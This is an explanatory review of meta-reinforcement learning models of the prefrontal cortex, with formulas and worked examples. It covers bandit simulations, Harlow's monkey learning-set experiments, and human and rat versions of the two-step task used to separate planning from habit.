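# Meta-reinforcement learning models of the prefrontal cortex in the Harlow and two-step tasks

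## The theory and the terms needed to test it

Meta-reinforcement learning models of the prefrontal cortex are computer simulations of how the front part of the brain might come to learn quickly. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications*, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) define it by the problem, whatever the method: an agent must improve its choices from rewards alone, without being told which action was right. In a meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) model, this slow learning trains a network with a memory on many related tasks, until it can master a new task of the same family far faster than the training itself proceeds.

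Researchers at DeepMind, an AI company in London, published the method in 2016 and turned it into a theory of the brain in 2018. Their simulations included two well-known experiments. In Harry Harlow's task, from 1949, monkeys looked for food under one of two unfamiliar objects. In the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, a first choice leads by chance to one of two places that may give a reward, and later choices are supposed to distinguish those who plan from those who act from habit. Networks trained only by reward behaved like the animals in both tasks. That raises the question of whether reward training alone can produce behaviour that seeks information for the sake of a goal, or only habits that fit their environment very well.

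### The puzzle about dopamine

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in short bursts, and the standard account treats these bursts as a reward prediction error: the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before. In symbols,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V(s) is the future reward the animal expects from situation s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts reward that comes later. A positive error means that things went better than expected. It strengthens the synapses behind the preceding action in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat that action. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, reviews the support for this account. Over the course of training the computed error moves backwards from the reward to the earlier events that predict it, as dopamine firing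 does, and artificial stimulation of dopamine neurons can drive learning. Jensen also notes that the simple version has come under challenge, and that some theories now give dopamine a role in signalling errors about salience and movement as well.

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex seem to do reinforcement learning of their own. In a study by Tsutsui and colleagues, monkeys chose between two visual targets whose chances of yielding juice kept changing, and prefrontal neurons encoded the target last chosen, the reward it brought, the updated values of the targets and the coming choice. The brain would then have two complete learning systems, one working through changes in synapses and the other through changes in activity. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) set out to explain why it would have both.

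One earlier account held that dopamine reinforces rewarded actions, while the prefrontal cortex plans using a model of the task. But dopamine signals also reflect task structure. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues trained monkeys on two targets, only one of which was rewarded at any time, and occasionally switched the rewarded target without warning. Once a monkey had found that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed too, before it had any new experience of that target. An error signal computed only from stored values should not change in this way.

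### Three premises and a claim

Wang and colleagues begin from assumptions that they regard as well grounded in earlier work:

1. The prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it, forms a recurrent neural network, that is, a network whose connections contain loops, so that its activity can preserve traces of past events. It receives perceptual information along with information about recent actions and rewards, and it puts out actions and estimates of value.
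2. A model-free reward-learning procedure, with dopamine carrying the prediction error, adjusts the synaptic weights of this network.
3. The learning takes place in an environment that poses a stream of related tasks, so the system has to keep inferring and adjusting.

Wang and colleagues' new claim is that when all three hold at once, the dopamine-driven procedure creates a second learning procedure that runs entirely in the network's activity. They call this meta-reinforcement learning. The slow change of weights across tasks is the outer loop, and the fast learning within a task is the inner loop. The two loops can learn at very different rates. In a simulated gambling task with shifting odds, the outer loop's learning rate was 0.00005, while the inner-loop rates they estimated from the network's choices were orders of magnitude larger. The inner-loop rates rose when the odds became volatile,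 as learning rates do in people.

The theory also accounts for the monkeys' dopamine responses. In the model, the value estimate V comes from the recurrent network, which has learned that the two targets switch between rewarded and unrewarded. The prediction error depends on V, so it reflects what the network has learned.

These results show that the three conditions can suffice in a simulated network, but not that brains work this way. The simulations leave out much. Most of them treat the whole prefrontal cortex as a single network without regional specialisation. Wang and colleagues aimed for robust qualitative resemblance and did not try to fit parameters to the animals' data.

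### The network and its training

The method comes from *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), which extended an older technique. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks on series of related prediction problems, giving the network at each step the correct answer from the previous step. Wang and colleagues instead gave the network its last action and the reward it earned, which is all the feedback an animal in an experiment gets.

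At each time step the network receives a description of what is in front of it (the observation), a code for its previous action, and a number for the reward that followed. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their bandit and two-step networks, performance fell to chance. According to the 2018 paper, any signal closely tied to reward, such as the taste of juice or dopamine itself, could replace the number.

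These inputs feed a layer of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, 48 of them in the two-step simulation of 2018 and 256 in the Harlow simulation. An ordinary recurrent unit has to learn how to hold on to a fact, whereas an LSTM unit remembers by default. It carries an internal state c from one step to the next, and learned gates, with values between 0 and 1, control what happens to it:

cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ tanh(W·[xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b)
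hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)

Here x is the input, h is the activity the units pass on, W and b are trained weights, and ∘ is element-by-element multiplication. The gate f controls how much of the old state each unit keeps, i how much new information it adds, and o how much of its state it outputs. Each gate depends on the current input and the previous activity.

The network computes two outputs from this activity. The first is a set of probabilities π(a|s), one for each available action, from which the program samples the next action. The second is a single number V(s), the network's estimate of the reward still to come. Because the network is recurrent, s covers the present observation and whatever the network's memory preserves of the earlier observations, actions and rewards in the episode.

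Training uses an algorithm called advantage actor-critic, in which the "actor" is the set of action probabilities and the "critic" is the value estimate. Over a stretch of k steps it adds up the discounted rewards and completes the sum with the critic's own estimate for what lies beyond:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

The prediction error is δₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ), a many-step relative of the dopamine signal above. The weights then move so as to reduce the loss

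Lₜ = −δₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + ½βᵥδₜ² − βₑH(π),

with δₜ held constant in the first term and Rₜ in the second. The first term trains the policy. If an action turned out better than the critic expected, its probability goes up, and if worse, down. The second pulls the value estimate towards the return that the agent obtained. The third contains the entropy of the policy, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is large when the probabilities are spread evenly. It discourages the network from settling on one action before it has tried the others. The coefficients βᵥ and βₑ set the weight of the last two terms; the 2018 simulations used 0.05 for both unless a task called for something else, with γ at 0.9. Nothing in the loss refers to a model of the task, which is why Wang and colleagues describe the outer loop as model-free.

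An episode is one task drawn from the family, such as one pair of Harlow's objects. The memory state resets when an episode begins, but the weights carry over. After training, the experimenters freeze the weights and give the network new tasks. Any improvement within an episode must then come from changes in the network's activity.

### One example: the two-armed bandit

A bandit problem offers a choice between options ("arms", after slot machines) with unknown odds of reward. In the version that Wang and colleagues used in 2016, each of two arms gave a reward of 1 with its own probability and otherwise nothing. For each episode, the researchers drew two new probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and kept them fixed for 100 trials. They trained the network on 20,000 such episodes, then tested it on 300 new ones with its learning rate set to zero.

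The frozen network still learned, sampling both arms and shifting towards the one with the higher expected reward, more slowly when the two were close. Performance is usually measured by cumulative regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm, summed over trials. The network had lower regret than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These figures average the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they reflect tuned rather than typical performance. Jensen has since reproduced the basic effect with openly available code.

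What the network learns depends on the family of tasks it was trained on. When the reward probabilities of two arms always summed to 1, a bad result on one arm was evidence that the other was better, and networks trained on such pairs used this link. On independent arms, they did worse than networks trained on independent arms. The inner loop is therefore specialized to its training family, and good performance on that family shows little about performance outside it.

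### Models and habits

The terms in which people dispute the two-step results come from two traditions. The first is computational. Under *model-free control*, an agent chooses by stored values of actions, built up from past reward, and does not consult what each action leads to. A typical rule nudges the stored value Q(s,a) after every experience:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

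where α is a learning rate and s′ the situation that followed. Under *model-based control*, the agent works out at the moment of choice where each action leads and what that outcome is now worth:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′).

The probabilities p(s′|s,a) are the agent's model of the world. The second formula needs less experience but much more computation, because possible futures branch at every step. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the model-free method as replacing computation with memory. The stored values reflect what actions were worth in the past, so if the outcome of an action becomes less valuable, Q(s,a) doesn't change until the agent tries the action again.

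The second tradition, the study of animal learning, defines its terms by behaviour. Behaviour is *goal-directed* if it changes immediately when the value of the outcome changes or when the link between action and outcome changes, and *habitual* if it does not. Dolan and Dayan require that goal-directed behaviour reflect knowledge of what the action brings about, and that the animal want that result at the time of choice. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine developed the standard tests, which Balleine's *Corticostriatal Intrusions* describes as a battery for both rodents and humans.

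*Outcome devaluation* tests whether an animal's actions depend on how much it currently wants their outcome. The review *Investigating habits* recounts an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and returned the animals to the lever. The lever now delivered nothing, because if the food had still arrived, an animal could have learned to stop pressing by fresh trial and error, and a model-free learner would have passed the test. Animals with moderate training still pressed less, so they must have connected the lever with a food they no longer wanted. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a later design, which trains an animal to perform two actions for two different foods and then lets it eat its fill of one. The action for the other food serves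 as a control.

*Contingency degradation* tests whether an animal knows that its action causes the outcome. After the animal has learned to press for pellets, the experimenter starts giving it the same pellets whether or not it presses. The food is as good as ever, but pressing no longer affects whether it arrives, so a goal-directed animal presses less.

An agent that recomputes the value of its actions will pass both tests as soon as it learns of the change, while one that relies on stored values will fail the devaluation test. Many researchers therefore treat "model-based" and "goal-directed" as the same thing, and the fMRI study *Motivational control of habits* still pairs the terms this way. Problems arise when researchers infer the mechanism from the behaviour.

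Jensen's account of the *successor representation* gives a counterexample. An agent can store, for each situation, how often it expects to visit every other situation under its present policy, M, and separately the reward in each situation, r. The values are then V = M·r. Suppose that starting left has led to a food room nine times in ten and to a water room the other time, and starting right the reverse. If food is worth 1 and water 0.5, left is worth 0.95 and right 0.55. If the agent is then fed until food is worth 0, one multiplication gives 0.05 for left and 0.45 for right. The agent switches to right at once without simulating any route, so it would pass a devaluation test. If the transitions between situations change, however, M is out of date and has to be relearned. People show some of this asymmetry, adjusting more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions in a simple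 sequential task that Jensen cites.

Inferring that an action is a habit because it persists after outcome devaluation is also unreliable. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that goal-directed actions can look like habits when the procedure fails to devalue the outcome. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that insensitivity to consequences defines habits only by what they lack, and discuss the proposal that habits are action sequences executed as a unit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* found evidence from a variant of the two-step task that people use model-free values and also plan over whole action sequences.

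In meta-RL, "model-free" describes the outer loop and leaves the inner loop unclassified. Wang and colleagues' two-step network (2016) made choices of the kind usually read as model-based, but they suspected that these came from a model-free procedure with a suitable representation of the task's state. They expected such training to yield methods in "a grey area between model-free and model-based RL". Terms for behaviour are therefore best kept separate from terms for mechanism. A *revaluation test*, which changes what outcomes are worth and checks whether behaviour changes accordingly without new trial and error, can show that a network's behaviour is goal-directed even while its mechanism remains unknown.

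### Using, stumbling on and paying for information

Information can be a goal too, if only an intermediate one. The *value of information* of a choice is the extra future reward an agent can expect from what the choice will teach it. Let W(b) be the most an agent with beliefs b can expect to earn over its remaining choices, and let b(a,o) be its beliefs after it takes action a and sees outcome o. Then

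VoI(a) = Σₒ P(o|a,b) W(b(a,o)) − W(b).

The value of information (VoI) is zero when nothing the agent could see would change what it does next, and it shrinks as fewer choices remain. For an agent that maximises total reward, an option with a lower immediate reward is worth taking when its extra VoI exceeds the immediate reward lost.

Quick learning alone is weak evidence that an agent acts on this quantity. An agent may simply adjust to the results of its choices, whatever its reasons for making them. The frozen bandit network does at least this, and its chance performance without the reward input confirms that it depends on the incoming results. An agent may also gain information through chance sampling. The network draws its actions at random from π, and the entropy term kept those probabilities spread out during training, so some early pulls of each arm would occur even if nothing in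 the network represented what they might reveal. In *costly information-seeking*, by contrast, the agent takes an option with lower immediate expected reward because of what it will reveal.

In one of the 2016 experiments, getting information meant giving up immediate reward. Of eleven arms, nine gave a reward of 1 and one, the target, gave 5, with the target's position changing from episode to episode. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and its reward identified the target, so 0.2 meant arm two and 0.7 meant arm seven. On the first of five trials, the informative arm had an expected reward of 0.55, against 1.4 for any of the others. Starting with it yields 0.55 plus four rewards of 5, or 20.55 in all, whereas trying the other ten arms until the target is found yields 11 on average. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then stayed on the target. Thompson sampling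 and UCB did not find this strategy, even though Thompson sampling was given the true probabilities.

The loss contains no bonus for information. The strategy arose because Rₜ includes rewards from later trials as well as the present one, so an early choice gets credit for the later rewards it made possible. The discount factor γ sets how much those later rewards count. In this experiment γ was 0.8 and the training window covered all five trials. With a γ of 0.1, which the 2018 team used for the gambling task with shifting odds, a reward on the next trial would count for only a tenth of its value, and training would give very little credit for gathering information.

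So reward training can produce a network that gives up immediate reward for information, but it is less clear that the network does so because of what it will learn. The informative arm was number eleven in every episode, so "pull eleven first" could be a fixed opening learned through the outer loop, with the trade-off between reward and information weighed only during training. The two criteria from animal learning suggest how to find out. One could cut the target's reward to 1, so that knowing its position is useless, or scramble the eleventh arm's rewards so that they no longer identify the target, and let the frozen network observe the change by some route other than its own pulls of arm eleven. If it still opened with arm eleven, its information-seeking would be a habit in the strict sense.

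## What monkeys, people and rats did in the two tasks

The bandit network with the informative arm could begin every episode by pulling arm eleven, which always held the clue. Harry Harlow's monkeys couldn't begin every problem with the same choice, because the objects were new each time. In each problem of his 1949 experiment, a monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which had food in a well under it. The monkey had to guess on the first trial. After that, the food stayed with the same object while the two objects switched between left and right, so a monkey that learned from the first trial could choose correctly from the second trial on.

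### Harlow's experiment

Eight monkeys were tested on 344 pairs of objects in the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, where a monkey reaches from its cage to a tray and pushes aside an object to get at the well beneath it. They had 50 trials on each of the first 32 pairs, six on each of the next 200, and an average of nine on each of the last 112. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) describes the procedure that became usual in such experiments. The monkeys first practise moving single objects for food. Once the problems start, every correct choice is rewarded. After a wrong choice the monkey cannot try the other object, and 10 to 20 seconds pass before the next trial.

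Medin reports that Harlow's monkeys chose correctly on trial 2 of the first eight problems 52% of the time, barely above chance. On the last 112 problems they were right on trial 2 more than 90% of the time, and almost all the learning on a problem took place between its first and second trials. Other summaries give different figures. *Structure learning in action* puts the eventual success rate on trial 2 above 95%, and *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, an article on comparing intelligence across species, reports a rise from about 65% to about 98% within some 60 problems. Medin's figures are the safest to use because he states which problems they cover.

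Harlow called the change from gradual learning to immediate solution the formation of a learning set. He defined it as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*). The monkeys were not carrying an answer over from one problem to the next, because a feature that marked the right object in one pair need not mark it in another. They were also not just getting used to the apparatus, because they had already learned to handle it by practicing with single objects.

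Performance on trial 1 stayed at 50% because practice cannot improve the first guess. Medin calls trial 1 purely an information trial, and the monkeys got better at using its outcome. A monkey can beat chance on its first choice if it gets the information another way. In *Vicarious Learning from Human Models in Monkeys*, two monkeys watched a person choose between objects and eat the food, and then chose between the same objects themselves. They were right on 73% and 71% of their own first trials.

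### Rules, hypotheses and expectations

A learning set can be summarized as "win-stay, lose-shift", meaning that the monkey chooses an object again if it had food under it and switches to the other one if it didn't. This rule describes a well-trained monkey's choices quite closely, but several kinds of learning could produce them, and the researchers who followed Harlow disagreed about which one did.

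Harlow himself looked at the mistakes. He found that they were systematic and sorted them into four kinds:

- choosing the same wrong object over and over, because of some liking for it or dislike of the other;
- confusing the object with its place, which shows up when the right object first changes sides;
- favouring the left or the right well whatever is there, a minor source of errors in monkeys;
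- trying the other object after finding food, which Harlow put down to a tendency to explore.

On his account, the right response is available from the start, and a learning set forms as the monkey gives up the wrong ones. The last kind of error is relevant to information-seeking, because once a monkey has found the food and knows that only one object covers any, the value of information from looking under the other is zero, and the monkey loses a piece of food by looking. This tendency persisted with training. Early on, monkeys do better after a correct first choice than after a wrong one, but well-trained monkeys usually do better after a wrong one.

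In 1959, Marvin Levine proposed that reward strengthens whole patterns of responding, which he called hypotheses, such as "choose left", "choose the object I like" and "stay with what won and leave what lost". Over many problems, the correct hypothesis earns food every time and the others only half the time, so the correct one gains strength and the rest die out. Levine estimated how often monkeys used each hypothesis from their sequences of choices, and his predictions of how often other sequences should occur were generally good. Monkeys seemed to use only position preferences, object preferences and the correct solution, apart from some random responding. This is the early account closest to meta-RL, because reward slowly strengthens a way of using outcomes that then solves each new pair of objects.

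Frank Restle's 1958 model put more weight on abstraction. He distinguished cues valid in every problem (such as which object had food on the last trial), cues valid in only one problem (the look of the right object), and cues that are never valid. Forming a learning set meant learning to rely on the first kind, the abstract cues, and to ignore the others. With suitable parameter values, the model fitted the learning curves of earlier experiments well.

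Monkeys remember old problems well, although Restle's model implies that practised monkeys should stop carrying over what they know about particular objects. Harlow also doubted that his monkeys could do much better than chance on the first trial of an old problem. But in several experiments monkeys retained solutions almost perfectly for at least 24 hours after as few as six trials, and young monkeys chose better than chance on 90 problems that the experimenters had accidentally repeated a month later. Some of this apparent memory may be preference. Bessemer found that practised monkeys forgot only those problems on which their first choice had been wrong. If a monkey picks the object it likes on trial 1 and that object is right, it will pick it again the next day whether or not it remembers anything.

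In Medin's own account, which needs no abstract rule, the monkey "does not so much learn how to learn as learn what to expect". On each trial it scans four cues (the two objects and the two positions), anticipates how much reward each will bring, and chooses the highest. After hundreds of problems, it expects more reward from any new object because new objects resemble earlier ones that had food under them. This raises both objects in a new pair equally, so it doesn't tell the monkey which is right, but it does raise them above the positions. The positions then stop competing for attention, and a small advantage for one object is enough to settle the choice. Medin's computer simulation reproduced the usual improvement within and between problems, the monkeys' pattern of errors, and the switch from doing better after a correct first trial to doing better after a wrong one.

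The learning curve alone cannot decide between these accounts, since Restle's abstract model and Medin's concrete one both reproduce it.

### What a piece of food told them

Other experiments used two-trial problems in which the outcome of trial 1 determined which object was right on trial 2. The four possible rules were to stay after food, shift after food, stay after no food, and shift after no food. Monkeys learned all four, with a different group trained on each. Staying after food was by far the hardest, and in a few experiments monkeys never learned it. If food simply strengthened the choice that led to it, this rule should have been the easiest. Medin suggests that a liking for new objects may have contributed, but he offers no firm explanation.

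Arthur Riopelle and colleagues replaced the food on the first trial with a marble. For some groups, the marble meant that the object above it would cover food on trials 2 to 6. These monkeys did at least as well as monkeys that had found food on trial 1, and perhaps slightly better, possibly because food distracts a monkey from the object it has just moved. Bowman varied how often the right object covered food. Monkeys learned efficiently when it did so on 100% or 75% of trials, but not on 50% or 25%. Performance at 50% and 25% improved significantly when a coloured marker under each object also showed whether it was the right one. The colours changed with every problem, so the monkeys had to work out what they meant each time.

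So monkeys can treat an outcome as a signal about what to do next, separately from how pleasant it is. These experiments changed what the food signalled but not its appeal, so it would take a revaluation test to determine whether the monkeys' choices were goal-directed.

If a monkey has learned that one of the two objects always covers food, an empty well under one object should be as informative as food, because the food must then be under the other. To test this, experimenters showed only one object on trial 1, with or without food, and introduced the second object on trial 2. This also prevents the monkey from choosing the object it already likes. The absence of food helped more than its presence throughout training, but Medin points out two flaws in the method. First, monkeys that have already moved many single objects for food may pay little attention to another one. In an unpublished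 study, Schrier and Harlow put the first object over the centre well, which they had otherwise used only to tame the animals, and the monkeys learned almost nothing from finding food there. The other flaw is that the second object is new whether or not the first one covered food, so a monkey drawn to new things will seem to have learned a lot from an empty well and little from a full one.

Lockhart, Parks and Davenport (1963) ran a more telling experiment, in which they replaced one of the objects after trial 1. When they replaced the object the monkey had not chosen, the monkeys were right on 85% of second trials. When they replaced the chosen object, leaving the unchosen object beside a new one, performance fell to chance, whether or not the monkey had found food on trial 1. A monkey that had found an empty well, and knew that one of the two objects always covered food, should have picked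 the remaining old object. These monkeys did not, although they were experienced in such tests. Their "lose-shift" apparently meant avoiding the object that had failed, without any inference about the other. Bowman and Takemura later trained monkeys on problems in which the unchosen object was always right on trial 2. Those monkeys mastered the problems, but much more slowly than monkeys that could rely on the object they had chosen, and they may have used the unchosen object's familiarity as a cue.

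### Variety, and the gap between trials

Meta-RL requires a series of related tasks, and the variety of problems seems to matter for monkeys too. Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on just six pairs of objects, and they then formed a learning set no better than animals without that training. Riopelle and Moon compared monkeys that saw ten new problems a day with monkeys that saw three new problems and seven repeated ones. When all the monkeys moved on to new objects, those that had seen only new problems did better.

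The variety may not have to be large. In another of Riopelle's experiments, five monkeys first learned ten preliminary problems and then 216 problems made from every combination of only four objects, so an object that was right in one problem was often wrong in the next. They did excellently on new objects straight away. The constant reversals may have helped them by making it useless to remember which object had been right before. Schusterman's chimpanzees needed even less variety. After repeated reversals of a single problem, they solved new pairs on the second trial from the outset.

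Stretching the gap between trials from 10 to 60 seconds lowered the performance of Riopelle and Churukian's monkeys by only about 5%. Putting other problems into the gap impairs the learning set more. Rhesus monkeys can learn long lists of pairs presented in rotation and remember them well the next day, but the rapid learning of new pairs develops when the trials on one pair follow directly on each other. *Prospective memory in the formation of learning sets by rhesus monkeys* (Murray and Gaffan, 2006) tested one possible explanation, that the monkey decides on its next choice as soon as it sees the outcome and remembers that decision across the gap. The monkey would then need no lasting record of what lay under each object, and would deliberate little at the moment of choice.

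### The two-step task

In Harlow's task, the monkey picks up an object to get the food under it, so repeating a choice because it was rewarded looks the same as choosing an object because one expects food there. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that separates the two by putting a chance event between the choice and the reward (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*).

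Seventeen healthy adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. Each trial had two stages. At the first stage, the participant had two seconds to choose between two boxes with Tibetan characters, which had no meaning for the task. Either choice led to one of two second-stage states, which differed in colour. If the first-stage options are A and B and the states are pink and blue, A led to pink 70% of the time and to blue 30%, and B did the reverse. The 70% transitions are *common* and the 30% transitions *rare*. The participant then chose between two more options in the state reached, and won money or nothing.

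The transition probabilities stayed fixed, but each of the four second-stage options had its own reward probability that drifted over time. It changed on every trial by a small random amount (a standard deviation of 0.025) and bounced back whenever it reached 0.25 or 0.75. The drift gave participants a reason to keep learning. Daw and colleagues regarded it as an extension of the devaluation test, because the value of reaching pink or blue changed constantly and they could repeatedly test whether first-stage choices changed with it.

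Suppose a participant chooses A, gets the rare transition to blue, picks one of the blue options and wins. What should the participant do next?

For a model-free learner, A has just led to a win. In the form of the algorithm that Daw and colleagues used, called SARSA(λ), the learner updates the value of its first-stage choice in two parts. With a₁ for the first choice and a₂ for the second,

Q(a₁) ← Q(a₁) + α(δ₁ + λδ₂), where δ₁ = Q(a₂) − Q(a₁) and δ₂ = r − Q(a₂).

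Here δ₁ is the surprise on reaching the second stage, δ₂ is the surprise on seeing the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the reward feeds back to the first choice. Suppose that A, B and the blue option are all worth 0.5, α is 0.5 and λ is 1. Then δ₁ is 0, δ₂ is 0.5, and the value of A rises to 0.75, so the learner chooses A again. The formula does not depend on whether the transition was common or rare.

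A planner would instead switch to B, because the win showed that blue is better than it seemed and B usually leads to blue. Suppose that each state has one option worth 0.5 and one worth 0.25, and that the participant had picked the better one in blue. With the same learning rate, the win raises that option to 0.75, while the best option in pink stays at 0.5. A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

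The same arithmetic gives the other three cases:

| After choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Planner's values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 0.75 and 0.50: stay | 0.675 and 0.575: stay |
| Rare transition, win | 0.75 and 0.50: stay | 0.575 and 0.675: switch |
| Common transition, no win | 0.25 and 0.50: switch | 0.325 and 0.425: switch |
| Rare transition, no win | 0.25 and 0.50: switch | 0.425 and 0.325: stay |

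Researchers therefore compare the *stay probability* across the four cases. This is the proportion of trials on which a participant repeats the previous first-stage choice. A model-free learner stays more often after a win than after a loss, whether the transition was common or rare. A planner does the same after a common transition but the opposite after a rare one, and this reversal is the model-based signature.

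### What people did

Daw and colleagues found both patterns in people. Participants were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win (p < 10⁻⁸), which a pure planner would not do overall. They also gave more weight to a win or loss after a common transition than after a rare one (p < 5 × 10⁻⁵), which a simple reinforcement learner would not do. The effect of winning was positive in 14 of the 17 participants and the effect of transition type on that weight in 10, with 7 showing both. Participants also tended to repeat their previous choice regardless of what had happened.

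Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid model that adds model-based and model-free values, with weight w on the model-based values and 1 − w on the model-free ones. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of participants ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. The median λ was 0.57, so the reward fed back only partly to the first choice. These values explain the shape of the averaged data. In the example above, they put A ahead of B by about 0.13 after a win on a common transition but by only about 0.05 after a win on a rare one. Such a person would still lean towards repeating the choice after a rare win, but much less strongly. The hybrid model fitted the group as a whole better than simpler models did, and Daw and colleagues estimated a 92% probability that it was the most common type in the population. This mixture of influences on choice does not prove that the brain has two separate systems, and the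 brain data made the separation look doubtful.

### The prediction error in the striatum

The experiment also examined activity in the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine signals from the midbrain and had seemed to carry the model-free prediction error. If a separate model-free system produced that error, this activity should not reflect the task's structure, even in people whose choices did.

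Daw and colleagues computed each participant's model-free prediction error at two moments of every trial, when the participant reached the second-stage state and when the outcome was delivered. They also computed how much the error would have differed if the predictions had been model-based. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the model-free error, as expected, but it also followed the model-based difference. The model-based contribution to this signal was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. A weaker version of the result appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe.

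A second analysis used the signal at the start of the trial instead and required fewer assumptions. When a participant was about to repeat the previous choice, the signal was higher if that choice had won, which fits model-free learning. The model-based signature was not significant on average (p > 0.4), but its size again correlated with w across participants.

These findings are hard to reconcile with a model-free system that has no access to knowledge of the task. They are less informative about dopamine itself, because the scanner measures blood oxygen. In the striatum, that signal probably reflects cortical input and local activity as well as dopamine, so its model-based part may not come from dopamine. Daw and colleagues cited dopamine recordings by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues as a hint that dopamine might behave the same way, and called for recordings from animals in a task with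 several steps.

They also offered an explanation that keeps a model-free learner in the brain. A planner does not need prediction errors about total future reward, because it learns transitions and immediate rewards separately. But a critic with a model of the task's structure could send such errors to a model-free actor. The actor would then store the actions that planning favoured and could later take them without planning. Behaviour that once required planning would become habitual, and the two-step task might not detect the change.

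### Incentives and instructions

How much planning people show depends on the version of the task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning earned people little extra money in Daw and colleagues' version. Choosing A instead of B raised the chance of reaching pink from 30% to 70%, and the chance of winning stayed between 25% and 75%. Even when pink and blue differed as much as they could, the right first choice raised the chance of a win by only 20 percentage points. Participants received 20 pence per win, so the right choice earned them at most 4 pence more on average, and usually much less. A later version of the task made planning more worthwhile.

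Instructions also affect how people choose in the two-step task. Daw and colleagues told their participants that each first-stage option led mainly to one of the two states, without saying which, and that these links would stay the same while the odds of winning changed. Participants also had 50 practice trials with other symbols. So they only had to fill in the details of the task's structure, whereas an animal would have to discover that structure from rewards. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that people chose almost entirely by planning when given fuller instructions, including a story that explained why rare transitions happened. Some of what looks like a model-free habit may therefore come from people misunderstanding the task.

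Even healthy people do not always plan, though. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports no evidence of model-based planning in a two-step task, either in patients with prefrontal damage or in two comparison groups. All three groups still picked the better first option more often than chance, so people can do reasonably well in such a task without planning.

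Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found that under some conditions a relatively small change to the two-step task makes purely model-free agents produce the supposed signature of planning. Animal versions of the task differ from the human one in several ways, so their results need careful interpretation.

### Rats

Rats have to learn the two-step task by doing it, because they can't be given instructions. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody published the best-known rat version in 2017, and *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes the procedure. A rat starts a trial by poking its nose into a centre port, then chooses between two side ports. One choice makes a left outcome port available 80% of the time and a right outcome port 20% of the time, and the other choice does the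 reverse. A sound indicates which outcome port is available. The rat then pokes a second centre port, a light marks the available outcome port, and the rat goes there and may get a drop of water.

This version has no choice at the second stage, which simplifies both the task and the analysis. The two outcome ports give water with probabilities of 80% and 20%, which swap at unpredictable times without drifting in between. A rat that always chose the side leading most often to the better port would get water on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials, against 50% for a rat that chose at random. Planning, or something that looks like it, therefore earns a rat considerably more water than random choice. Removing the second choice also avoids a problem in an earlier adaptation, *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, which used the same two places for four end states,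 so some of the animals may have confused them.

The rat has to learn which outcome port is good, but it can choose only between the choice ports. To choose well, it must connect the water at the left outcome port with whichever choice port usually leads there, or have learned a response that has the same effect. In Harlow's task, by contrast, a monkey chose between the same objects it was learning about.

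Miller and colleagues used a regression that predicts each choice from several past trials at once. A learner that updates its values gradually is still influenced by trials further back, so an analysis of only the previous trial can mistake a slow learner for a different kind of learner. Each past trial falls into one of the four cases in the table above. For each case and each number of trials back, the regression estimates a weight, which measures how strongly such a trial pushes the rat towards making the same choice again. In a planner, common wins and rare losses push towards repeating the choice, while rare wins and common losses push away from it. In a model-free learner, wins push towards repeating it and losses push away from it, whatever the transition. The weights also show how quickly the influence of an outcome fades.

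The rats' choices looked like those of planners, with much less sign of model-free learning than in people. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into either the dorsal hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory and navigation, or the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe. Silencing either region reduced the influence of model-based choice, according to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*. This is stronger evidence than brain scans of people can provide, because it shows that the planner-like pattern depends on these regions, whereas scans show only that the pattern occurs alongside activity in them. It does not establish that the rats looked ahead at the moment of choice, since a learned strategy that imitates planning could depend on the same regions.

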